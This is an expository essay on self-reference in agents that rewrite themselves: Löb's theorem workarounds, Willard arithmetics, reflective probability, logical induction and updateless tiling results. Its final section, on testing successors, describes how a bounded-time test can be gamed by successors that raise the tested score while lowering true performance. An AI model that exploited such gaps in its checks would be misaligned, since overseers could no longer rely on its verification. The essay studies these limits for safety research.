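Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the basic system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or such a sentence with any number of △s in front. But he also notes that we can satisfy the axioms by calling every sentence assertible, including 0 = 1. If we start from PA + ¬Con(PA), the system proves △(0 = 1). So we again have to know that the theory is sound before we can rely on △, and the agent can't prove that it is.

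### Giving up positive introspection

Ahrenbach keeps ordinary arithmetic and changes the logic of belief. We have seen that S4, S5 and KD45 become inconsistent for an agent with self-referential sentences. For S5 this takes an extra step, which is to derive positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ (where K means "the agent knows"), from the truth of knowledge and negative introspection. Since what is known is true, Kφ implies ¬K¬Kφ, and negative introspection turns this into K¬K¬Kφ. Negative introspection also gives ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, and putting K on both sides of that gives KKφ. A system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief also fails. It proves that the agent believes its beliefs are true, so by Löb's theorem the agent believes everything.

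Both of Ahrenbach's replacements omit positive and negative introspection. They keep the truth axiom Kφ → φ, the principle that knowledge implies belief, the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and the axiom that it never believes both φ and ¬φ. To connect belief with evidence, each adds one axiom:

- **Reasonable belief:** if the agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ.
- **Supported belief:** if the agent believes φ, it doesn't *know* that it doesn't know φ.

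Supported belief is weaker than the axiom "if the agent believes φ, it believes that it knows φ", which Ahrenbach rejects because positive introspection for belief would follow.

The previous section showed that a sentence about the agent's *knowledge* of that sentence makes such a logic inconsistent. Allowing self-reference only for belief doesn't save these logics either. Here B means "the agent believes", and k is Smullyan's sentence, with k ↔ ¬Bk.

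1. If Kk, then k is true and the agent believes it. But k implies ¬Bk. So the logic proves ¬Kk.
2. The agent knows every theorem, so K¬Kk.
3. By supported belief, Bk implies ¬K¬Kk, which contradicts line 2. So the logic proves ¬Bk, which is equivalent to k.
4. The agent therefore knows k, which contradicts line 1.

Since reasonable belief implies supported belief, both logics are inconsistent for an agent that can form k. Being unable to derive Löb's theorem isn't enough to make a logic safe.

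We can see from the argument which assumptions to remove. If we drop both new axioms and allow self-reference only for belief, we can interpret B as Feferman's predicate and "the agent knows φ" as "φ is true and the agent believes φ". All the remaining axioms then hold. No sentence can refer to its own status as knowledge, because no formula defines truth. The agent can be confident that its beliefs are consistent. However, it no longer knows in general what it believes, and we lose the connection with evidence that Ahrenbach wanted.

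### Arithmetic without multiplication

Since the 1990s Dan Willard has built theories that prove their own consistency in a much more literal sense than Weaver's do. They give up the usual assumption that any two numbers have a product.

Willard takes subtraction and division as basic operations and uses them to express "z is the product of x and y". His theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. They still prove many laws of multiplication, such as "if z is the product of x and y, then z is the product of y and x". We can also add every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", translated into his language.

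The usual argument fails at D2, where we joined a proof u of φ→ψ to a proof v of φ. If the codes of u and v have 100 digits each, the combined code has about 200 digits, so it is about as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that doesn't prove that any two numbers have a product can't conclude that the combined proof exists for arbitrary u and v. Our justification for line 4 of Löb's derivation therefore fails. D3 has the same problem, since proving inside the theory that a proof is valid takes a longer proof.

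This explains why the standard argument doesn't apply, but Willard also has to show that the theories are consistent. Their consistency axiom states that no proof derives a contradiction from the theory's axioms, including this one. Here "proof" means a semantic tableau, a kind of proof that breaks formulas into their parts and has no modus ponens. Roughly, the argument is this:

1. Suppose there is such a proof of a contradiction, and let p be the smallest code of one.
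2. A tableau has to build up any large number it uses, and each addition at most doubles the largest number so far. With a suitable coding, every number in the tableau is therefore smaller than p.
3. For numbers smaller than p, all the axioms are true. This includes the consistency axiom, because p is the *smallest* code of a contradiction.
4. A tableau that uses only true instances of axioms can't reach a contradiction.

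Step 2 fails with multiplication. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A short proof could then reach numbers larger than its own code, including p, where the consistency axiom is false.

The restriction to tableaux also matters because modus ponens lets a proof use lemmas, which can establish the existence of huge numbers in few steps. Solovay, building on work by Pudlák, showed that a consistent theory that proves every number has a successor can't prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs with modus ponens, even if it treats addition and multiplication only as relations.

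An agent using one of these theories could hand over to a copy of itself for ever and prove each time that the copy's tableaux never lead to a contradiction. But it needs to prove that if the copy proves b safe, then b is safe. In the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … we derived this from consistency by provable Σ1-completeness, which again requires longer proofs to exist. The agent would also find planning difficult, since it can't prove in general that a computation with x² steps has a last step.

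### A probability for every sentence

The remaining proposals give up certainty. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz looked for a way to assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence, including sentences about P. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for its own language, but it doesn't rule out a symbol for probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post announcing the result, states the main principle:

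if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

So whenever one of the agent's probabilities lies in an open interval, the agent is certain that it does. Consider a sentence λ equivalent to "P(λ) < 0.3".

- If P(λ) is less than 0.3, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain of λ, and P(λ) = 1.
- If P(λ) is greater than 0.3, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that λ is false, and P(λ) = 0.

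Both cases lead to contradictions, so P(λ) = 0.3. If the principle also covered exact values, the agent would be certain that P(λ) = 0.3 and therefore that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0. With strict inequalities, the agent is certain only that P(λ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. It gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P(λ) is slightly below 0.3, as λ requires.

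Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. In a comment on the post, a participant compares the loss of exact values to programming, where programmers avoid relying on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

For every n, the agent is certain that P(λ) is within 1/n of 0.3, yet it gives probability 0.3 to P(λ) being less than 0.3. No real number satisfies all of these conditions. The agent therefore gives some probability to models in which P(λ) is below 0.3 by an infinitely small amount, much as PA + ¬Con(PA) has only models with infinitely long "proofs".

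The post admits that the theorem doesn't tell us how to compute P, and that nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. A commenter found a decision problem where the principle doesn't help. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1". Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. The commenter describes an assignment with P(G) = 0.1, so G is false and A would pay 10. But the agent is certain that it will choose B, and the principle doesn't restrict its beliefs about what would happen if it chose A. It can believe that G would probably be true in that case, so it chooses B.

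### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

Knowing your own probabilities is different from trusting them. Trust requires, roughly, that if you learn you will give φ a probability above 0.9 tomorrow, you give φ at least 0.9 now. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version of this in *Logical Induction* (2016).

Logical induction treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true, and its price is the agent's current probability for φ. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Demski describes this as a weaker form of the usual requirement that nobody can arrange bets that are certain to take money from the agent. A bookmaker with unlimited computing power would always find such bets.

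Suppose the agent doesn't trust tomorrow's price. Let C be "tomorrow's price of φ is above 0.9", and suppose today C costs 0.50 and "C and φ" costs 0.40. The agent's probability for φ given C is then only 0.8. A trader can buy one share in "C and φ" for 0.40 and sell 0.9 of a share in C for 0.45, which leaves 0.05. If C is false, both are worthless. If C is true, the share in "C and φ" is worth as much as φ, which is more than 0.9 and so covers the 0.9 the trader owes. The trader keeps the 0.05 in both cases. If such prices kept coming up, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering them.

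The actual theorem replaces C with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price rises above 0.9, because φ could be the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence is below 0.9". Given C, that sentence is false. But its price settles very close to 0.9, where the gradual condition hardly applies, so the sentence doesn't violate the theorem. This is the same technique as the strict inequalities.

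Unlike Christiano's assignment, a logical inductor is computable, although extremely slow. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, with no indication of when it starts. Demski points out that the early prices can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, not the actions a successor has to take.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski's 2025 paper with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport concerns actions. Their agent considers whether it expects a better result from modifying its later self than from leaving it alone, rather than trying to prove that its successor is safe. It uses *updateless decision theory*, which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In the version relevant here, the agent evaluates one decision at a time.

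Suppose that the agent could rewrite itself today so that it is forced to take action a tomorrow. The main theorem is that it has no reason to:

1. Rewriting itself is worth as much as behaving the same way today without rewriting anything, and then taking a tomorrow anyway. This is a fairness assumption, since it excludes environments that reward or punish the rewriting as such.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
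3. The agent expects its own choice tomorrow, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as tomorrow's part of the best combination.
4. The agent knows what rule it will follow tomorrow, so it already takes this choice into account when it evaluates today's options. The best of them is therefore at least as good as the rewriting.

The agent doesn't need to predict what it will do tomorrow, which is an advantage over a simpler theorem in the same paper, where it chooses all its actions in advance. But the argument assumes that the two decisions don't interfere with each other. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 if it presses green both times and $5 if it presses red both times. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

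Step 3 is the weak point, as Demski and his coauthors agree. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. In a way the Löbian obstacle has come back as an assumption, since this agent expects what the agent at the dam couldn't prove, that its successor's choices would be good. There is no inconsistency, because an expectation isn't a theorem, but the paper doesn't construct an agent with such expectations. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe an attempt to improve the theorems using Garrabrant's idea of letting the different decision points communicate.

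*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces step 3 with learning. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is wrong by at most ε, the rest of the argument doesn't magnify the error, so rewriting never looks better by more than ε. An agent that repeats its decisions and learns from the results can then reduce the *average* error to zero. This requires either that its choices in the two situations are independent of each other, or that it keeps trying out every combination of actions, though less and less often. (There is also a weaker result, for agents that need only be optimal within a limited range of situations.)

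An average can hide rare but serious mistakes. If the agent makes one in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it has made only six after a million rounds, and the average still goes to zero. For an agent that rewrites itself, one such mistake might be enough to cause a disaster. We also would not want the agent to try every combination of actions at the dam.

### Testing successors instead of trusting their proofs

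We could also leave the agent's reasoning unchanged and have a separate program test each proposed successor. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no program can do this perfectly. Suppose a test always gives an answer, accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and let the current agent score 0. A self-referential construction like the diagonal lemma gives a candidate that runs the test on itself and outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected, so the test is wrong about this candidate either way.

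Letting the test make random choices doesn't help. If it is wrong at most a third of the time, a program that goes through all its possible random choices and gives the majority answer would be a perfect test. Asking for only one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a single candidate that is good exactly when the search doesn't select it.

This limit is milder than the Löbian obstacle because Moser and colleagues rule out only tests that accept every real improvement and nothing else. A test that rejects everything never makes a dangerous mistake, and a test that accepts some real improvements and nothing else may be quite useful.

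Changing what counts as an improvement restores both guarantees. If we consider a limited number of candidates and run each for a limited time, we can try them all. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. But when we try candidates this way, the guarantee covers only their scores over the limited time. For example, a 1,000-day test of a dam can't detect a flood on day 1,001. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of successors in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one.
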